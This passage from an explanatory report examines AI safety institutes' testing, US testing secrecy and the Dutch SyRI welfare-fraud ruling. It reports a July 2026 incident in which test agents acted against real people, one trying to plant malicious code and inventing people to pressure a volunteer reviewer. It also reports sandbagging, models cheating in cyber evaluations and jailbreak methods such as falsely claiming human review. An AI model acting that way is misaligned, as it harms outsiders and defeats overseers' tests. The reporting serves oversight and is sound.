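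But an institute could publish how often each leading model gives a worse account of a letter when the same content is written in dialect, and let a court or an equality regulator decide what to do about it. Choosing which dialects to test would be no more political than choosing which weapons or crimes to study, which the institute already does.

The reply also depends on a regulator being ready to do the work. When Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee about bias, he referred her to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which is a grant competition, and to his department's work on AI assurance, which encourages companies to check their systems but has no power to punish anyone. Britain does have regulators with legal powers over discrimination and data protection, but he did not mention giving them more money or access to frontier models. The AI Security Institute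 has since moved to the Cabinet Office, away from the department that Kyle said was dealing with bias.

Besides its work on criminal misuse, the institute has tested how models influence people, so it has not abandoned social questions altogether. Rachovitsa doubts that its newer research agenda leaves much room for such subjects. Researchers at the Edinburgh Futures Institute argue that no field has learned more about a technology's safety by narrowing the range of experts it consults. People who study how welfare offices use software may know about failures that a specialist in cyberattacks would not think to test for.

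The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in 2024 that the safety institute work with sector regulators to test products where people use them, perhaps starting with the AI tools that the government was trying out on its own staff. Parliament would give both the safety institute and the regulators power to demand access to models and training data, and to block unsafe releases. The safety institute would bring technical skills that few regulators have, and rely on the regulators for the legal authority it lacks. Companies might have to pay part of the cost through fees or levies, as drug makers and banks already do.

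## What institute testing has found and changed

The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal assumes that a safety institute has skills worth lending to regulators. A safety institute's tests protect people only if a developer gives the testers access, the testers find a flaw, the developer fixes it, and the fix prevents harm. There is good evidence of access and findings, some evidence of fixes, and very little evidence of prevented harm. Most of this evidence comes from the institutes themselves or the companies they test.

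### Access before release

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had evaluated more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations given access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. That is an achievement for a body that cannot demand access, but a fragile one, because AISI lost early access to new American models for 17 days that autumn.

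A developer that gives institutes early access to a model doesn't have to wait for a good test result before releasing it. The British and American institutes published their joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after the model's release in October 2024. They found that *jailbreaks*, prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, usually worked on it, even when the testers took them from public sources. The institutes noted that other models had the same weakness. Anthropic may well have judged the risk acceptable, and the model was far less capable than today's, but the company had no duty to explain that judgement to the public.

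Tests before release can also come too late, since developers use new models inside the company first. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) warns of unintended actions by agents "operating in an internal research or privileged-access setting". The institute has started to address this by attacking the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own agents, but it has less experience with these monitors than with models about to be released.

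### Capabilities and safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. In a biology study, people without expertise who used a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure as those who had only the internet.

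The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes "huge strides" in safeguards but acknowledges that every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way. AISI's testers timed how long they took to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works across a range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, they needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

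A forty-fold increase is large, but it measures how long particular experts took with the methods they had. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Safeguards have evidently made attacks harder, which probably stops many casual attackers, but they have not kept out skilled ones.

In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own in one set of its tests was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had become faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from beginning to end. AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the most advanced closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A fix to a closed model therefore gives only limited protection if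 people can soon download an open-weight model with the same abilities.

Some findings are more useful to possible victims than to developers. AISI showed in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. The UK technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said other countries were strongly interested in learning from AISI's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). AISI also worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders could use advanced models to stay ahead of attackers.

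Outsiders can't easily check the exact figures, because AISI withholds some of its tests. The overall trend is easier to believe, since developers and other evaluators also report rapid gains.

### From a finding to a fix

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying "dozens of vulnerabilities" before models were deployed, citing the science department's annual report for 2025–26. There seems to be no public figure for how many of them the developers fixed. The best accounts of individual fixes come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both described their work with the two institutes in September 2025.

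The clearest case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. In July 2025 the US centre found two security flaws in it. Other protections made the flaws look useless to an attacker at first, but the centre's engineers combined them with *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where they were logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

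That fix protected privacy as well as security. For example, someone who asked an agent to fill in a benefits form might have left it logged in to an account containing her medical and financial history.

From May 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by attacking them, first in ChatGPT Agent and later in GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations for danger. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by enforcing its policies or retraining the *classifiers*, the filters that detect dangerous requests.

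Government testers built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's filters did not recognise them. Anthropic wrote that it restructured its safeguards to deal with this type of attack, because blocking the one example would have left the system open to similar attacks. The testers also got past early filters by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request.

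The companies chose which cases to publish, and a story about a flaw they fixed makes both the developer and the institute look good. A developer would probably not publish a flaw it judged too expensive to fix. Still, the descriptions are specific and include embarrassing weaknesses, and in the ChatGPT Agent case the fix followed the finding so closely that the test almost certainly caused the change. Outsiders cannot tell whether an attacker would have found the same flaws before OpenAI did.

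### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The US centre's best-known public report, from September 2025, compares models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. The centre ran the models on its own computers, so it did not need DeepSeek's cooperation.

It found that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as agents built on American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did.

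The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, called the report a political attack and pointed out that it contained no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors in DeepSeek's models. People who run a downloaded model on their own machines also need not send any data to China. But the hijacking risk exists wherever the model runs, so a company that used R1-0528 to read customers' emails would face it even on its own servers.

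The test of political claims is weaker because it looked only for distortion that favoured the Chinese Communist Party, so a model that repeated American government talking points would not have lost marks. The White House's AI Action Plan, which called for removing misinformation from NIST's risk framework, had recommended checking whether Chinese models agree with Communist Party views. Censorship in a widely used model affects people's right to receive information, but a fair test would ask the same kinds of question about claims favoured by any government.

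The two institutes have since examined another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found in July 2026 that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The result is harder to dismiss as national promotion because the assessment was joint, although both governments have an interest in the outcome.

### How AI changes political opinions

AISI's largest published experiment tested how far chatbots can shift political views, and why (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). The experiment bears directly on rights because freedom of thought and fair elections depend on people being able to form their own opinions.

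Researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated how much they agreed with a political statement and then talked to a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared participants' later ratings with those of a control group. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

The two most effective methods were extra training for persuasion, which raised a model's effect by as much as 51 per cent, and better instructions, which raised it by as much as 27 per cent. These increases are relative, so if an ordinary model moved people by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a 51 per cent increase would mean moving them by about 15. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point on average, and making the model larger also had less effect than training it to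 persuade.

The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. More than a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

The findings complicate a common rights argument about political persuasion, which focuses on campaigns that use personal data to target voters. Limits on such data protect privacy, but on this evidence they would remove only a small part of a chatbot's persuasive power. A rule about accuracy, or about disclosing who instructed the model, might reduce that power more.

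The experiment probably overstates what would happen in an election, because the participants had agreed to discuss politics, while a voter can close the chat or never open it. In another AISI study, with 2,858 participants, talking to ordinary chatbots improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet. A model's effect therefore depends heavily on what the person who sets it up wants it to do. No developer can fix this with a patch, and neither study led to a publicly documented change in a model.

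AISI's RealityTest benchmark also checks, in five languages, whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. These projects weaken the claim that a technical institute lacks the methods to study effects on the public, though AISI's remit still excludes bias.

### The incident in AISI's own tests

In July 2026 a routine AISI cyber test endangered people outside the test. AISI had asked agents to break into a simulated network. It had given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as evaluators commonly did to measure a model's full capabilities. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system and found that some agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July.

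In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. The reviewer rejected the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and disclosed the incident in August. It has found no evidence that the incident caused harm.

AISI's figures for the 122 runs of the test give the following breakdown by model.

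| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about a fifth of its runs, but this is not a rate to expect elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier one. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it could not complete the task legitimately. But agents sometimes went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI could not tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

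AISI was running the test, detected the problem and admitted its own mistakes, so this incident is poorly explained as publicity for the developers' products. Some commentators suspected that motive in such incidents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Most of what is known comes from AISI, but GitHub, the platform where much of the activity took place, confirmed that some of it broke its rules. AISI also announced plans for a review by METR, an independent evaluator.

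AISI accepted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. After pausing its riskiest cyber tests, it resumed most evaluation around the start of October with the new security controls and redesigned tests. AISI described this as the first phase. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) later examined why Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of its task, and Anthropic did its own analysis.

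The incident also led researchers to look for the same behaviour in other models. In September AISI reported simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on shared software more often than the company's earlier models. This is probably the best example of AISI learning from a failure. But the software reviewer the agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part, and had no say in how much risk AISI's tests could impose on them. Someone taking a rights-based approach would ask for rules on that before the next test.

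### Why a clean result proves little

A test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failure proves much less, because better elicitation might have succeeded. The US centre demonstrated this in January 2025 with a test of agent hijacking. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the centre's experts developed new attacks for the same agent, the best one worked 81 per cent of the time. Giving the attacker 25 attempts instead of one also raised the average success rate on a set of tasks from 57 to 80 per cent.

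Even a long series of failures leaves room for a small but important risk. Suppose a model fails *n* independent attempts at a task. The highest success rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Even if 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who tried 200 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. AISI has also found that letting agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear, so a model that fails in testing might succeed for a criminal who gives it more.

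Models can also recognise a test. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its operators was. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do (*sandbagging*). To find out whether testers would notice sandbagging, one AISI team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another team tried ten methods but could not reliably tell them from honest ones. Further training often revealed the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove deception.

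In July 2026 AISI reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. An agent that exploits a flaw in the test to find the answer may score highly without having the skill the test was designed to measure. Evaluators therefore have to read records of what agents did as well as count their successes, and AISI has released software to help with this.

A test result that shows no harmful behaviour can also go out of date. Computer Weekly reported that none of the models in the December 2025 Trends Report had shown harmful spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, AISI's own agents invented people to deceive a stranger. Jake Taylor, who set up the US centre and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the ability to check AI systems is falling further behind their capabilities. He calls for public, standardised testing tools.

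A public authority would still learn little about its own service from better tests of models. A model that summarises letters accurately in 99 per cent of an institute's tests might do worse on handwritten letters from people in distress, and welfare office staff might be too busy to read the originals. AISI has begun to collect evidence from outside the laboratory, including an analysis of 177,000 tools that people have built for AI agents. The analysis shows what agents are equipped to do but not whether they treat people fairly.

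### Whether anyone is safer

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The directors stressed how uncertain they were, but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

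This is a sobering judgement from an institute that has spent three years helping developers improve their safeguards. It means that a growing list of fixes cannot show that the next, more powerful model will be safe. The fixes are still useful, since closing a flaw in ChatGPT Agent protects the people who use it now. An institute that studies danger has some incentive to emphasise it, but in the letter AISI also admits the limits of techniques it works on itself.

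Figures for actual attacks don't settle the question either. Burnham told a parliamentary committee the next day that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack that forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions. The total might have been higher without AISI, or might partly reflect better detection. To measure AISI's effect, researchers would need to know how often attackers tried a method after a developer had blocked it, and whether they succeeded by another route. Developers hold most of those records.

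The attack on the department also shows that security work can matter to the people rights groups defend. A claimant can lose access to a benefits service if criminals break into it, just as she can if a fraud model flags her.

So far the letter's most visible effect has been on the government. In a transcript published by the committee member Liam Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister quotes the letter and proposes four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good. He also credits conversations with AI companies and other leaders, so the letter was only one influence. The transparency principle would have developers report incidents rapidly, which could supply some of the missing evidence about whether fixes work. It is only a proposal for now, and developers still decide how much of that evidence to share.

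## Who controls the institutes

Developers also decide which models an institute sees before release, while governments control its budget, mandate and leadership. The case for technical bodies assumes that they can report what they find even if someone powerful would prefer they didn't. In 2026 both leading institutes came under pressure that tested this assumption, mostly from one government.

### Dependence on companies and governments

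The institutes rely on companies for access, information and staff. AISI cannot demand access, and a tester who sees only what the developer provides can't easily tell what is missing. The influence of staffing is harder to judge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two of the early institutes' best-known recruits, had both worked at OpenAI. People with that background understand how companies build models, but may also share the companies' views about which risks matter, or hope to work for them again. There seems to be no public evidence that a tester has softened a finding for a past or future employer.

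Governments have more direct control. A minister can cut an institute's budget or replace its director without having to show that its tests were wrong. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

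OpenAI has asked policymakers to give more money and support to the centre, which tests the company's models. The request is weak evidence that OpenAI controls the centre, because a well-funded tester is more likely to find flaws in its products.

### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the term further and leaves the determination to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, who must consult other officials.

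The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model under development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. A hospital network or power company with early access could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its systems before criminals obtained the model. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

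This arrangement gives the leading role to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. They must consult NIST, the US centre's parent agency, but NIST does not make the final determination.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) identifies several ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. Major developers could decline to take part, the government could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the problem. Storing sensitive details about models on federal computer systems would also make those systems attractive to hackers.

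According to the same analysis, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows this may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" review.

### A framework that outsiders could not read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at a meeting the next day. The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it.

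Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules by September, but the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer that doesn't know what the government is looking for can't easily judge whether to ask for a review.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued federal agencies over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

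The lawsuit quickly produced 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

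### Seventeen days without early access

The same White House office was involved in AISI's loss of access. On 24 September Politico reported that the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September.

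A senior official gave Politico two reasons for the White House's request. One was that "they're American companies". The other, reported in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

The security reason has some merit. If a model can find weaknesses in hospital software, each additional organisation that holds it before release increases the risk of theft. But British hospitals need protection too, and a delay leaves AISI less time to warn them. Once the model is on sale, AISI can use it like any other customer, but attackers can use it too.

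The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to a summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That matches the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption was probably longer for Mythos 5.1. As access returned, the British government was preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

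AISI had spent almost three years earning developers' trust, but it lost early access because the US government intervened, which could happen again. British voters can't remove the American officials who made the request, and a British minister can only ask them to change their minds.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, while AISI still had no access, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement on how the companies would police themselves. It called for internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee at each company to consider the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Companies were already taking some of these steps. Each would presumably choose and pay its own auditor, as employers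 do under New York's law on hiring tools.

Trump called the White House's safety accord with major AI developers "morally binding". The White House announced no way of enforcing it, as Duball (2026) reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI, but he didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers.

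Self-policing can stop a risky release, as when OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the meeting. But the next day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Outsiders usually learn about ignored warnings only after something goes wrong or someone leaks company emails.

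According to the accord, it might make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". On 9 October Trump's new AI task force went further on one point, saying that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This could give the government information that the accord left to the companies, though the announcement is not an act of Congress.

### The American testers move closer to the president

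Three days later Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials from the US centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

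In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that politics would influence decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. This is plausible for a body with a small budget and no permanent leader, especially if it needs cooperation from much larger security agencies.

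There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a test result. Such a change would be hard to detect, because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Congress began asking in August why it had stopped. NIST still publishes draft guidance on test methods, such as how to run an uplift study, but this guidance doesn't show how any particular model performed.

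Independent British results would be one of the few ways outsiders could notice that an American finding was too favourable. The September request from Cairncross's office made that comparison harder. Cairncross would now also supervise some of the American testers, giving one official influence over both sources of evidence.

### When one agency sets the test and marks it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu sees a similar problem in the NSA director both setting the standard and making the final decision on whether a model meets it. She argues that without outside validation, no independent expert can catch errors, and the framework loses credibility.

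Suppose the benchmark tests whether a model can break into office computers but not into the machines that control water treatment. The agency that designed the test may find a low score reassuring, while an outsider might ask why the water systems were left out. If the threshold is too low, a harmless model could also go through an unnecessary review, and its developer would have no independent person to ask for a second opinion.

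The order is slightly less clear than Liu's objection suggests. Several departments develop the benchmark together, and the sentence about the director's decision could refer mainly to the threshold. Developers then ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model is covered. The unpublished framework may specify who answers them. If that is someone other than the NSA director, publishing that part of the framework would answer much of the objection without revealing any test questions.

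### What secrecy costs the people affected

The case for keeping the test itself secret is strong because both attackers and developers could exploit the details. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. That comparison has limits, because a record of a successful cyberattack may show others how to repeat it, a risk that crash-test videos don't pose.

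Affected people lose a way to challenge decisions. A small city's welfare office might want early access to a covered model to check the security of its computers, which hold claimants' bank details and medical histories. If the government and the developer chose other partners, the office would not know what criteria it had failed to meet. Its claimants would probably never learn that a decision had affected the security of their records. Under a standard clause, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

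Even a fully public benchmark would not show a claimant whether a fraud model treats her fairly, because the process covers only cyber capabilities. She has an interest in knowing whether the government chose a sensible threshold, who checked it and what happened to models that exceeded it. Officials could publish much of that without releasing the test questions, just as AISI already publishes general findings about named models while withholding dangerous details.

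European law gives this argument limited support. The EU's Court of Justice ordered the release of harmonised standards partly because they have legal effects. A voluntary American framework formally has no legal effects, even if developers feel they must follow it. The government can therefore use the framework to influence companies without giving the public the access that would normally come with a law.

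### Comparing the remedies

The main proposals address different problems.

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand access | An institute would no longer depend on a developer's goodwill | Ministers could still cut its budget or narrow its remit |
| Independence set out in law | Ministers would find it harder to influence findings | Developers could still refuse to share a model |
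| Outside assessors | Someone other than the NSA would check the test | The public might still see no results |
| Published criteria | Applicants could see why officials chose or rejected them | Criteria alone don't provide an appeal |
| Parliamentary oversight | Elected representatives could question officials | A friendly majority might not ask hard questions |

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) proposed making AISI an independent body by law. The British government was then reportedly planning a bill that would do this and make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. AISI would advise ministers, regulators and the public, with limited political control over its work. The paper points to the National Data Guardian, who is legally independent of the health department and writes guidance but leaves enforcement to the Information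 Commissioner.

The paper warns against delay, citing the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was meant to become independent of government but never did, and became less effective as a result. AISI has since moved closer to the centre of government, into the Cabinet Office. The move may help it get a prime minister's attention, but doesn't protect it from one who dislikes its findings.

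The same proposal would let AISI share relevant information with sector regulators and the public while respecting trade secrets. For example, if AISI's testers noticed that a model misread letters written in dialect, they could tell the equality regulator. The proposal also cautioned against defining AISI's role only in terms of national security, five months before the government renamed the institute.

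To address the NSA's double role, Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks the existing defence contracts make this manageable.

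These centres would be much more independent of companies than of the government. The Defense Department would choose them, and they already work with the agencies whose benchmark they would check. They could still find technical mistakes, but might hesitate to tell an important client that its whole approach was wrong.

Liu wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The welfare office in the example could then see whether public services that hold sensitive records qualify. This seems the easiest reform to adopt, because describing eligible organisations reveals little about the test. An office that met the criteria but was refused would need a way to request a review.

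Legislators can help where full publication would be dangerous. Some committees already examine intelligence agencies' work in private, and their members could check a classified benchmark on the public's behalf. They would need technical advisers who don't work for the agency or the developers. Informal oversight has limits. Congress asked questions in August, but the Associated Press still found in November that the US centre had stopped publishing its research. Congress can also change the law, and the proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

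### Whether legal powers would cost trust

The Tony Blair Institute's paper opposes making AISI a regulator because this would undermine its position as a trusted technical body. Cooperation has given testers access to things that legislators might not have thought to require, such as OpenAI's prototypes with some protections removed. An engineer may describe a weakness more openly to someone who wants to help fix it than to someone who could fine the company. Company lawyers might insist on giving a regulator only what the law required.

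This is a good argument against having the same people test models and punish developers, but a weaker one against a power to demand access. Air accident investigators can require evidence but cannot fine an airline, and a separate regulator decides on enforcement. AISI could work similarly, with developers sharing additional material voluntarily. But if its findings regularly led to fines by another agency, companies might still become cautious.

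The loss of access in September weakens the argument from trust, but legal powers might not have prevented it either. Under a British law, OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced conflicting demands from London and Washington, and could have released their models later in Britain or not at all. But the law would have required them to justify withholding a model, whereas under a voluntary agreement they could decline to comment.

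Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access to models. It could help British firms become trusted evaluators, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and research ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers, they think AISI could act as an honest broker on technical questions. This work would make AISI useful even when a developer withholds a model, but it could not replace a test that finds a flaw before release.

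The EU AI Office may provide better evidence about trust because, unlike AISI, it has legal powers over developers. But those powers were due to start only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether companies share less with it than with AISI.

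## What rights-based governance has achieved, and what it needs from technical bodies

Rights law has a longer record to judge, because courts have had legal powers over governments for much longer than the EU AI Office has had them over developers. Like standards and institutes, it should be judged by whether it changed what systems did to people, and how soon.

### The Dutch system that the court could not examine

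The best-known case concerns SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or risk indication system), a fraud model that let Dutch authorities combine their records to look for people who might be cheating on benefits, allowances or taxes. It grew out of cruder experiments, including a project launched in 2005 that compared water companies' consumption figures with the declared living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. SyRI got its own legal basis in January 2014, and some members of parliament later said they should not have passed the law without a debate.

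To start a project, two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, applied to the social affairs minister. A separate agency replaced names with codes and linked the files, which could include 17 categories of data, from tax and housing to fines. The risk model assigned points for each warning sign, more for rarer ones, and marked anyone whose total reached a preset cut-off as a potential hit. Analysts at a government inspectorate then decoded those records, removed what they judged to be false alarms, and decided which people the participating bodies would receive risk reports about. A report could stay on file for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person named in it.

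A coalition led by the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists sued the Dutch state in March 2018. The coalition included two privacy groups, an organisation that protects the privacy of psychotherapy clients, a national council representing benefit recipients, and two writers. The trade union confederation FNV joined them. Dutch judges may not test an Act of Parliament against the constitution, so the coalition relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

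The state accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, so it had to justify the interference. The Hague District Court (2020) agreed with the state that fraud was a serious enough problem to justify some interference, and it did not require the state to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

But the court could not establish what SyRI was. The coalition described it as a dragnet that used deep learning, while the state said it was a simple decision tree. The state would not disclose the model or its warning signs, even to the judges, arguing that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court accepted ministers' statements that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

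This secrecy decided the case, because the court held that without some insight into the model, or other safeguards to compensate, nobody could conclude that the interference was always proportionate. A person could hardly defend herself against a risk report if she didn't know what had triggered it. The state had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The court saw a risk that the model would make links based on poverty or an immigrant background, and could not tell whether the inspectorate's checks removed that risk. The court also objected that each participating body decided for itself whether its data were necessary, so no independent person reviewed a project as a whole.

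Secrecy hurt the state in this case because the state had admitted the interference and needed evidence to justify it. Secrecy usually helps whoever runs a system. In a discrimination case, for example, the claimant normally has to produce some evidence first.

On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the legal provisions on SyRI were not binding on the organisations whose claims it had admitted or on the people they represented. It refused to order the state to disclose the risk models or delete the data, so people did not learn from the case how SyRI had scored them.

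### What the ruling changed

The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using it in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the Dutch employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems in response, and that many municipal councils questioned similar local systems. The state secretary who decided not to appeal said she intended to keep exploring risk models in social security.

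Losing the SyRI case may have done the government little harm. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, write that SyRI apparently never found much fraud. They also think the ruling has few formal consequences for other systems, because the court objected mainly to a lack of transparency. A government that explained its model better might win a similar case.

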